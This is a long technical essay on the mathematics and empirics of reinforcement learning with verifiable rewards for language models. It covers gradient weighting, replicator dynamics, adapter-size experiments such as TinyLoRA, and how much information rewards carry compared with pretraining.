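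When a model trains on many tasks, the choice of which function of the pass rate p to maximise affects how much weight each task gets. Let d be the average gradient of the successes on a task minus that of the failures. The formulas in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) imply that REINFORCE with a baseline moves the model by about p(1−p)d and GRPO by √(p(1−p))d. Maximising ln p would move it by (1−p)d. At a pass rate of 1 percent the three multipliers are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.99, so only the logarithm gives hard tasks the most weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm, on the grounds that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series ln p = −(1−p) − (1−p)²/2 − … Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. Maximising the logarithm also takes many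 attempts in practice, because at a pass rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

Rejection sampling is older than its use on language models. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017, a slow search finds good moves in a game, a network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. STaR applied a similar loop to written reasoning in 2022. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR as generating one solution per problem and training on those that reach the right answer, restarting from the original model each round. For difficult problems, STaR puts the answer in the prompt and asks the model for reasoning that leads to it. Later versions sample many attempts per problem and continue training from the latest model.

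### Where the mathematics of selection appears

Biologists and game theorists describe selection with the replicator equation. If a share xᵢ of a population has trait i, and the trait has fitness fᵢ, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where f̄ is the population's average fitness. A trait grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average.

The replicator equation also describes a softmax policy trained by the natural policy gradient, with reward in place of fitness. A natural gradient step maximizes improvement for a given change in the policy's probabilities, measured by KL divergence, while an ordinary gradient step does so for a given change in the parameters. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the natural gradient update in closed form. The update multiplies each probability πᵢ by exp(ηAᵢ), where Aᵢ is the advantage and η the step size, then rescales the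 probabilities to sum to 1. For a tiny step, exp(ηAᵢ) is about 1 + ηAᵢ, so πᵢ changes at the rate πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), as in the replicator equation. Here rᵢ is the average reward of behaviour i and r̄ is the average over all behaviours.

The plain gradient is closer to what developers use. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that it changes the score of behaviour i by πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), whereas the natural gradient changes it by rᵢ − r̄. A behaviour's probability therefore slows its growth twice, once in the score and once in the softmax. In the prime number example, 11 and 13 both grow at 60 percent per unit of training time under the replicator equation. Under the plain gradient, 11 initially grows at 26 percent and 13 at 14 percent.

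Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) that this gap persists. In a mixture of fixed behaviours, both gradients eliminate every behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. But the natural gradient preserves the ratios among the behaviours that tie for best, while the plain gradient keeps widening them in favour of whichever was more common at the start. The GRPO update above widened the ratio of 11 to 13 in this way, from 3.0 to 3.8. A natural gradient step that left 9 at the same 40 percent would have kept the ratio at 3.0, with 11 at 45 percent and 13 at 15 percent.

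An update can even make a correct answer less likely. Suppose one right answer has a probability of 50 percent, another right answer has 1 percent, and 49 wrong answers have 1 percent each. One averaged plain-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the common right answer to 56 percent and lowers the rare one to 0.88 percent. The rare answer's score rises, but the common one's rises so much more that every other answer loses probability.

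Real training falls between these two pictures. A language model's scores all depend on the same billions of parameters, so changing one answer's score also changes others in ways that neither equation includes. Many developers also add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calculates that each round of GRPO with this penalty, if it reached its exact optimum, would multiply the reference probability of every success by one factor and of every failure by another. The ratios between the probabilities of successes would then stay the same as in the reference model, as the replicator equation predicts.

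### How far selection moves a policy

KL divergence also measures how much pressure a method of selection applies. Consider drawing n attempts and keeping the best. Rank every possible attempt by the fraction u of attempts that are worse, so that a random attempt is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The chance that all n attempts fall below u is uⁿ, so the best of them has probability density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is the average of the logarithm of that density:

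KL = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

since E[ln u] is −1/n for the best of n attempts. Ties between attempts can only lower this, so it is an upper limit. The best of 8 moves a policy by at most 1.20 nats, or 1.7 bits, and the best of 1,000 by at most 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Each doubling of n buys less than one extra bit for twice the sampling.

Keeping only the successes is simpler. Every failure drops to zero, and every success becomes 1/p times likelier, so the logarithm of the ratio is the same for every surviving attempt and

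KL = −log₂ p bits

No other policy that always succeeds is closer to the original. A task that the model solves one time in four is therefore 2 bits from always being solved, because its successes must become four times as likely and each doubling takes one bit. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.002 bits per token, so the trained model can write almost as it did before and still go from 25 to 100 percent. A task with a pass rate of one in a thousand is only about 10 bits away, but it is much harder to train on because finding a success takes 1,000 attempts on average, compared with four for the first task.

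The pass rate p here is for a single task. If a model scores 25 percent on a benchmark because it always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, −log₂ p is infinite for the unsolved problems, so the model is not 2 bits from a perfect score. The distance also depends on which passing policy the model ends up with. In the prime number example, the nearest policy that always passes keeps the probabilities of 11 and 13 in a three-to-one ratio and is 1.3 bits away, while the policy that always answers 11 is 1.7 bits away.

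### Two kinds of credit

With outcome rewards, gradient descent assigns credit to each parameter only in the sense that it works out how to make an attempt more likely. It doesn't determine whether the attempt should become more likely. Given an attempt, the training program can calculate exactly how a small change to each parameter would affect the probability of each token, in as much detail as in pretraining. But in pretraining the text determines which token to favour, whereas here only the reward does, and it provides at most one bit for the whole attempt.

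A 1,000-token solution might reach the right answer because of one clever substitution on the third line, but also contain an unnecessary detour in a later paragraph. The update gives the substitution and the detour the same weight. It pushes some tokens harder than others, but only because they were less likely. An odd phrase in the detour can therefore get a bigger push than a decisive step the model was nearly certain to take.

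Over many attempts the effects of such irrelevant features cancel out, but until then habits that did nothing for success can still gain ground.

### What failed attempts contribute

Experiments comparing GRPO with rejection sampling have produced conflicting results on how much failed episodes matter. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, so failures might only make the estimate of it steadier.

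Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems from a set of about 860,000, drawing four new attempts per problem from the current model. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 23.6 percent to 56.3 percent with GRPO, and to 56.1 percent with a refined version of rejection sampling that limits how far each batch can move the model. Rejection sampling was ahead for roughly the first hundred rounds, but then the variety of its output collapsed, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it.

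Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then compute a statistic such as a count or median. Each method trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 100 problems, using 19,200 attempts, and only rejection sampling had its settings tuned. GRPO still reached 78.8 percent on new problems, compared with 69.6 for rejection sampling and 67.3 for the untrained model.

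The two results are consistent because the equivalence between rejection sampling and a policy gradient holds only while the attempts come from the current model. Chaudhry's rejection sampling drew all its attempts from the original model and then trained on the successful ones several times. Hard problems made up about a third of the training set but only 595 of the 7,961 successes it kept, because the original model rarely solved them. GRPO drew new attempts at each of its 300 steps, so problems the model couldn't solve at first could contribute later. GRPO raised accuracy on the hard third of the test from 29 to 58 percent, while rejection sampling barely changed it.

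Chaudhry ran rejection sampling for three rounds, drawing new attempts each round and using only problems the original model sometimes solved. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. Learning from failed attempts may explain part of the rest, but the experiment can't separate its effect from any effects of GRPO's higher learning rate, larger number of attempts and far more frequent resampling.

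The clearest benefit of training on failures is that it helps keep the model's attempts varied. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that raising the probability of a sufficiently likely attempt lowers the entropy of the model's output, and that reducing its probability raises the entropy. Training on successes alone therefore makes the output less varied at almost every step. Chaudhry cites a 2025 study by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues in which penalising failures alone often matched GRPO, while rewarding successes alone improved the first attempt but reduced the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts.

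A failure also shows what to avoid without showing what to do instead. Penalising it frees probability, and *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that most of this probability goes to options that were already likely. In the prime number example, penalising a single 9 raises the score of 11 by 0.3 and of 13 by 0.1, which is harmless because both are right. If the likely alternatives are also wrong, most of the freed probability goes to other mistakes.

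Xiong and colleagues saw this kind of harm when they ran REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Training improved more when they removed the problems that every attempt had failed than when they removed the problems that every attempt had solved. GRPO automatically ignores both kinds of problem, and they concluded that this explains most of its advantage over REINFORCE.

GRPO also works poorly when successes are scarce. In a programming experiment in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), fewer than 2 percent of attempts succeeded. Over the run, the log-probability per token rose by 0.020 nats for correct programs and by 0.066 nats for incorrect ones. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 21.2 to 21.4 percent. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of successes, which left GRPO unable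 to single out what they had in common. Shared text may also have contributed, since a correct program and an incorrect one can differ by only a few tokens.

### When a common shortcut crowds out a better procedure

Dwarkesh Patel has asked why models that excel in coding competitions still leave foreseeable bugs in ordinary code. He suggests that reinforcement learning favours simple heuristics because the model samples them often. A heuristic that matches a type of problem to a familiar line of thought succeeds often enough to become more common. The model rarely tries a more general procedure, such as stepping back and considering the best approach, so training has few chances to reward it and it becomes rarer still.

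The replicator equation supports only part of this. If the two procedures succeed equally often, it leaves their ratio alone, and if the general one succeeds more often, it eventually wins however rare it was. The plain gradient is less forgiving. Suppose a heuristic succeeds 60 percent of the time and a better procedure 90 percent, and the model always uses one or the other. The better procedure's share x grows at the rate 0.3x(1−x) under the replicator equation and 0.6x²(1−x)² under the plain gradient. Solving for the time it takes to reach half of all attempts gives:

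| Starting share of the better procedure | Time under the replicator equation | Time under the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 1% | 15 | 180 |
| 0.01% | 31 | 16,700 |

The two columns use different units, so only their trends can be compared. Making the better procedure a hundred times rarer, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, doubles the time under the replicator equation and multiplies it by more than 90 under the plain gradient. A real run could end long before then. Both columns also assume smooth averages, but a real run has to sample the procedure before it can reward it. At a share of 0.01 percent, a batch of 512 attempts has a 5 percent chance of containing the procedure at least once.

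Hennes and colleagues observed a similar delay in a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails afterward. By then, the plain gradient had made tails so unlikely that the learner was slow to return to playing it. An algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation adapted quickly.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) notes that GRPO adds to the imbalance by giving every correct attempt in a group the same advantage, so a form of solution that appears five times gets five times the credit of one that appears once. The paper proposes shifting credit toward the rarer correct solutions. Li and colleagues describe the same feedback loop and counter it by leaving successful attempts out of the update whenever the model's entropy falls too low. This increased by half the share of problems in a competition set that the model solved at least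 once in 32 attempts.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment with arithmetic puzzles provides some evidence against Patel's worry. Some puzzles asked for a result, which suits working forwards, and others asked for an unknown starting number, which suits working backwards. After fine-tuning on both styles, the model used each at random in about half of its attempts. After GRPO training, it matched the style to the problem, and its accuracy on harder puzzles reached at least 95 percent. Even when nine out of ten training problems favoured working forwards, the model kept working backwards on the rest. But because both styles were common at the start, the experiment didn't test what happens to a good procedure that the model rarely uses. Models that had learned only one style never began using the other, and their accuracy levelled off at 50 to 60 percent.

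## Testing the count by limiting how much of the model can change

If the rewards in a training run carry only a few hundred thousand bits, the change they make to a model should fit into a small number of parameters. Supervised fine-tuning should need more parameters, because its loss also trains the model to reproduce the wording of every example. Researchers can test this by freezing the model, adding a few trainable parameters, and measuring how much of the improvement from training the whole model remains.

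The standard tool is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are large grids of parameters. LoRA leaves each matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant γ:

W′ = W + γBA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so together they have 8,192 parameters. At rank 16, B has sixteen columns and A has sixteen rows. The added parameters form an adapter.

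### Rank 1 against the whole model

Thinking Machines tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They tried a range of learning rates in each condition, because the wrong rate can make an adapter look weak. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. They chose Llama-3.1-8B for the main reinforcement learning runs because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematics performance.

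At rank 1, the adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. It reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems, including the set of 10,000. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and the fully trained model had almost identical learning curves. They also developed the same behaviors, such as backtracking and checking their work.

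In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, only high-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning. Lower-rank ones followed its loss curve for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Some of LoRA's other shortfalls did not come from limited capacity. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. Adapters on only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, did worse in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than equally large adapters on the matrices that process each token separately.

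The rank-1 result agrees with the count but is only a weak test of it. Thinking Machines assume 2 bits per parameter, which would let the adapter's 3 million parameters hold 6 million bits. The rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or about 50,000 by the tighter count. The adapter would have had enough room even if each episode had supplied ten bits.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues made the test much harder with an adapter called TinyLoRA, which can shrink to a single parameter. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix W into UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, Σ holds the strength with which W amplifies each one, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest directions, with r = 2 in the main experiments, and computes

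W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The P's are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the v's, each of which scales a preset mixture of W's strongest directions. Different weight matrices can share the same v's. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 adapted matrices, seven in each of 28 layers, so an adapter with 13 parameters has to reuse them across the network. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes.

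The first test used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 7,500 of which are for training. GRPO training made three passes over these with four attempts per problem, and an attempt earned a reward only if its final answer matched the correct one exactly.

| Trainable parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
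| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

The baseline is uncertain. A later table in the same paper, which uses baselines from an earlier study, lists the untrained 7B model at 88.2 percent and the 3B model at 76.0 percent. If 88.2 is the right comparison, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters added about 3 points instead of 15, while supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters made the model worse.

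Morris and colleagues also trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the models on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to the competition exam AIME. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | 100,352 or 129,024 | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
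| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

The smallest adapters fell further behind full training here. Training 13 parameters gave the 7B-Instruct model about two thirds of its gain from full training, and training 16 gave the 3B model less than a third. For the mathematics model, training even 100,352 parameters gave only four fifths of the gain. It scored 30 percent on AIME with that adapter and 40 percent with full training, though AIME has only 30 problems.

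Morris and colleagues argue that the gap between the two training methods arises because rewards separate useful features from irrelevant ones, while the loss on worked solutions does not. Under supervised fine-tuning, a small adapter therefore uses some of its few parameters to fit details such as phrasing, which it does not have to fit under reinforcement learning.

### What a tiny adapter can and cannot show

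An adapter's capacity limits what training can store in it, but doesn't measure how much information the rewards supplied. The GSM8K run had 90,000 episodes, whose rewards carried at most about 52,000 bits by the tighter count, while the adapter's thirteen parameters hold 208 bits. The experiment therefore shows that a useful update can be described in very few bits to anyone who already has the base model and the fixed random matrices. The update can be this small because it draws on abilities the base model already has.

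The short description does rule out one explanation, which is that training stored the answers to thousands of problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a general version of this. If an update takes C bits to describe and training used m problems, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is unlikely to fall below training accuracy by much more than

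√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where δ is the accepted chance of error and each problem gets many test attempts. With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, this is about 10 percentage points. The guarantee assumes that the base model had no earlier contact with the training problems, which may be false for Qwen.

Morris and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making answers longer. In that case, the adapter size needed depends heavily on how much the model had already learned in pretraining.

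The supervised comparison also changes two things at once, because it puts a loss on every token and trains on solutions that the model didn't write. At a surprise of about one bit per token, a 200-token solution by someone else contains around 200 bits for the model to absorb. On a problem the model already solves 76 percent of the time, making it always succeed in its own words takes only about 0.4 bits (−log₂ 0.76). A fairer comparison would use rejection sampling to fine-tune the same 13 parameters on the model's own successful attempts. If that also reached 91 percent, the source of the text would explain the gap better than the loss on every token does.

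Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a full-sized teacher by reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to train a student through TinyLoRA. In this method, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher provides a correction at every token. In mathematics, the student earned about 10 percent more reward than one trained directly on pass-or-fail rewards for the same number of steps. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. A tiny adapter can thus learn well from feedback that carries many more bits per episode than a reward does, so its success with rewards is poor evidence that rewards carry few bits.

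Failures of small adapters are also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports that rank-1 adapters and other extreme reductions severely limited gains in reasoning, contrary to Thinking Machines' findings. A rank-1 adapter in a large model usually has room for far more bits than the rewards contain, so lack of room probably isn't the cause. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that performance was steady across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones. Larger batches and larger groups of attempts didn't fix the collapse. Both results suggest that an adapter's shape can matter as much as its size.

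### Measuring what training stored

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured stored information directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They first trained adapters to memorise random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict only by storing them. On a small model, the adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, so the figure Thinking Machines used was reasonable.

They then trained the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter on three-digit addition, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 77 percent to about 94 percent with GRPO and to between 93.5 and 96 percent with supervised fine-tuning. To estimate how much each adapter had stored about its 2,000 training examples in particular, they measured how much better it predicted those answers than new ones, and subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about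 193 bits and GRPO about 57. Both amounts are a tiny fraction of the millions of bits the adapter could hold, and they exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general.

In a second task, the model had to look up facts in the prompt, but some training questions had secret answers that were not in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent of the information in eight-digit secrets. GRPO stored no information about either kind. It never sampled a correct eight-digit answer, and in 1,536 attempts at the most frequently repeated two-digit secrets, it sampled the correct answer between zero and ten times.

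The eight-digit result is what the count predicts. In the two-digit task, the rewards contained enough information to identify the secret, but GRPO failed to store it. There are only 100 two-digit codes, so a learner that crossed off each failed guess would find the right one within 100 attempts. In the addition task, GRPO did store some information about answers that the model already produced often.

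### How far the weights move

Another approach is to let every parameter change and measure how far the weights move. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared released versions of open models before and after each training stage. Two long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by about 37 percent of their overall size, supervised fine-tuning by about 15 percent, and reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model by 0.06 to 0.15 percent.

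Moving a model a short distance can still change its behaviour a great deal. Shiromani also measured how much an update shifts the model's next-token probabilities compared with a random change of the same size. The pretraining updates had about the same effect as random changes, supervised fine-tuning had about five times the effect, and reinforcement learning from a base model had 388 to 1,508 times the effect. However, the effect per unit of distance falls as supervised fine-tuning moves the model further. At equal distances, the released reinforcement learning updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the effect of supervised fine-tuning in a controlled run on another 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the apparent difference between the two methods therefore seems to come from how far each one moved the model.

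Researchers also dispute how many of the parameters change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had changed only 5 to 30 percent of their parameters, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 percent. They then repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time, which they called a small subnetwork. This produced almost the same models, with equal or better test scores.

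Rounding explains much of this. Models usually run on weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, where an update must exceed roughly 0.00008 to change a weight of 0.02. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the bf16 value. Training programs commonly keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small updates add up. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of parameters had non-zero gradients at each step, while about 99 percent of the bf16 weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that over 99.4 percent of the 32-bit weights changed in a GRPO run, compared with under 1 percent of the bf16 weights.

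In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding hides small updates but argue that it doesn't fully explain why weights appear unchanged. With a more careful comparison, they found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Five runs from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43 percent expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model steers larger updates towards certain regions.

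Shiromani's experiments suggest that the learning rate plays a large role in how many weights change. When training kept no 32-bit copy of the weights, supervised fine-tuning also left most of them unchanged at low learning rates, and far fewer at high ones. Even if the small subnetwork is real, it is weak evidence about the number of bits in the rewards. Five percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million parameters, enough to hold hundreds of millions of bits.

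### What would count against the one-bit account

If capacity limits small adapters, the account predicts that feedback with more bits should need larger adapters, and that pass-or-fail training shouldn't need more parameters just because the attempts get longer. Zhu, Alur and Kang's distillation result already weakens the first prediction.

A more direct test would hide random information in the grader. Suppose the grader randomly picks which of four possible answers to reward for each of 10,000 prompts. The list of rewarded answers contains 20,000 bits. The model, which has no tools and starts with no preference among the answers, attempts each prompt once. At a pass rate of 25 percent, its rewards carry at most 0.81 bits each, or about 8,100 bits in total. If the trained model's probabilities could reliably compress the list by more than 8,100 bits, either the account would be wrong or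 the model would have received information by another route. A much smaller saving would be consistent with the bound and show how much of the rewards' information GRPO leaves unused.

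## Comparing reinforcement learning's share of compute with its share of information

A developer can spend most of a model's training compute on reinforcement learning while nearly all of the information in the model's weights still comes from pretraining. To compare the two shares, suppose pretraining uses N tokens that carry i bits each, and reinforcement learning uses E episodes of L tokens each, with h bits in each reward. If every token costs about the same to process, the ratios of reinforcement learning to pretraining are

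compute: EL / N

information: Eh / Ni

Dividing reinforcement learning's compute relative to pretraining by its information relative to pretraining gives iL/h, where i is the number of bits in a pretraining token, L is the number of tokens in an episode and h is the number of bits in a reward. The number of episodes and the amount of pretraining cancel out. At 3 bits per token and 1 bit per reward, the ratio is 30,000 for episodes of 10,000 tokens and 3 million for episodes of a million tokens. A developer who used as many tokens for million-token episodes as for pretraining would get about one three-millionth as much information from the rewards as from pretraining.

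### Checking the three bits and the one bit

These rates come from Ord's calculation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and Ord estimates that a model that also uses the preceding text gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

Ord bases his estimate for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1, which first used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and then about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. If a typical episode has more than 10,000 tokens, the reward supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, Ord uses tests by the evaluation group METR, in which OpenAI's o3 could use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord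 guesses that the model writes a million tokens per task, in which case training on such tasks would supply less than one bit per million tokens.

The 3-bit figure is the least certain of these numbers. If 2.8 of those bits are entropy that training can't remove, only 0.2 bits are left to learn from.

Ord checks the figure against GPT-4's size. A trillion parameters hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits for each of 10¹³ training tokens. This assumes 30 bits per parameter, nearly the full width of a 32-bit number, but Tan and colleagues' adapters could store only 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. If whole models are similar, GPT-4 could store 0.2 to 0.34 bits per training token, and the gap for million-token episodes shrinks from 3 million to a few hundred thousand.

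The estimate of one bit per reward is too high for most episodes, because a reward carries a full bit only when the pass rate is 50 percent. The estimate also leaves out what agents read in files or on the web, so the comparison is least reliable for the long agentic tasks where the gap looks largest.

Assuming equal arithmetic per token is a reasonable approximation. Training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, two to process it forward and four to compute the gradient. In reinforcement learning the model also has to generate the token, which takes about two more. This extra third is small compared with a factor of thousands. The approximation is less accurate for time on the chips, because generating text one token at a time leaves them waiting for memory.

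### The count for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. That makes 5,324,800 episodes, so pass-or-fail rewards carry at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. If every question had a single correct answer, the tighter limit of log₂ 17 bits per group would reduce the maximum to 1.4 million bits.

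The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, they carried about 44 trillion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model's 671 billion parameters could store only 1.3 trillion bits.

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the GPU-hours (hours of running one chip) that pretraining and reinforcement learning took on the same type of chip. Pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 0.14 million. R1-Zero was one part of that reinforcement learning work, so its share is somewhat smaller.

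| Measure | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | up to 0.14 million | up to 5% |
| Tokens, if attempts averaged 5,000 | 14.8 trillion | 27 billion | 0.2% |
| Bits, at 3 per pretraining token | 44 trillion | at most 5.3 million | 0.00001% |
| Bits, at 2 per parameter | 1.3 trillion | at most 5.3 million | 0.0004% |

Assuming 3 bits per pretraining token, pretraining supplied about 8 million times as much information as reinforcement learning. Each pretraining token carried about 15,000 times as many bits as a token in an episode, and there were about 560 times as many pretraining tokens. Counting only the information the weights can hold reduces the ratio to 250,000.

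The average of 5,000 tokens is an approximation, because the attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 steps. The growth was roughly linear, so the total number of tokens rose with the square of the number of steps. If that continued, a hundred times the compute would yield only ten times as many rewards. Lengthening episodes can therefore reduce how much each further tenfold increase in compute adds, whereas a fixed inefficiency leaves that amount unchanged and only postpones a given gain.

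### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning's share of compute has risen far above DeepSeek's 5 percent since early 2025. The American lab Reflection released the open model Beam in October 2026. By Lambert's figures, Beam's pretraining took less than 4.1 million GPU-hours and its reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million, which is more than 63 percent of the combined total. For Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about four times as much compute as pretraining, or 80 percent of the combined total. That estimate depends on a guess about how many chips the pretraining used.

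These shares measure time. To convert them to shares of arithmetic, Epoch AI assumes that developers use 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. For Beam, the midpoints of these ranges imply that reinforcement learning accounts for a little under half of the arithmetic, and the extremes imply a share between about 20 and 70 percent.

*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam's run had more than 100 million episodes. Each episode used about four minutes of one chip's time. The reward also penalised unnecessary tokens, but this doesn't raise the one-bit limit, because the penalty can be calculated from the attempt and the penalty rule without the grader. One hundred million episodes therefore carry about 100 million bits of pass-or-fail information. At 2 bits each,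 Beam's 501 billion parameters could hold about a trillion bits, so a stage that took most of the GPU time supplied rewards worth about 0.01 percent of the model's capacity. Information the agents read in their sandboxes would be additional.

The leading closed labs publish less about individual models. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The estimates cover all the compute the two companies use, including for serving users. Pretraining's share falls from 67 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 7 percent in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5 to 55 percent. The later quarters are projections, and post-training includes fine-tuning.

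Total compute, even without a breakdown, limits the possible number of rewards. backslashN (2026) reports, from Anthropic's statements, that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. If half of that went to reinforcement learning on a model with 100 billion active parameters, at eight operations per parameter for each token, it would cover about 60 trillion tokens. That is about 60 million episodes of a million tokens each, which would provide at most 60 million bits from pass-or-fail rewards. An actual breakdown would be better than these assumptions, and compute allocation is one of three things that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports to the public.

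### Why neither share measures influence

OpenAI's models suggest that influence on behaviour does not follow the number of graded predictions. If it did, a developer using 1,000-token episodes would have to put 99.9 percent of the tokens into reinforcement learning for it to matter as much as pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o. In Kaplan's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904 and o3 has about 0.902. But on Anthropic's capabilities index they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining, reached a loss of 0.876 and scored only 137.

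Rewards account for only part of those 22 points, because the later models also had other post-training and write much longer reasoning before they answer. Still, the gain is far larger than a one-millionth share of the information would suggest.

Compute share also errs in the other direction, because it gives early and late training equal weight. Microsoft AI (2026) describes log-linear improvement in the reinforcement learning of its model MAI-Thinking-1, meaning that each equal gain requires multiplying the total compute so far by the same factor. On such a curve, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. A developer who stopped at 10 units instead of 100 would use a tenth of the compute and keep half the gain made since the first unit.

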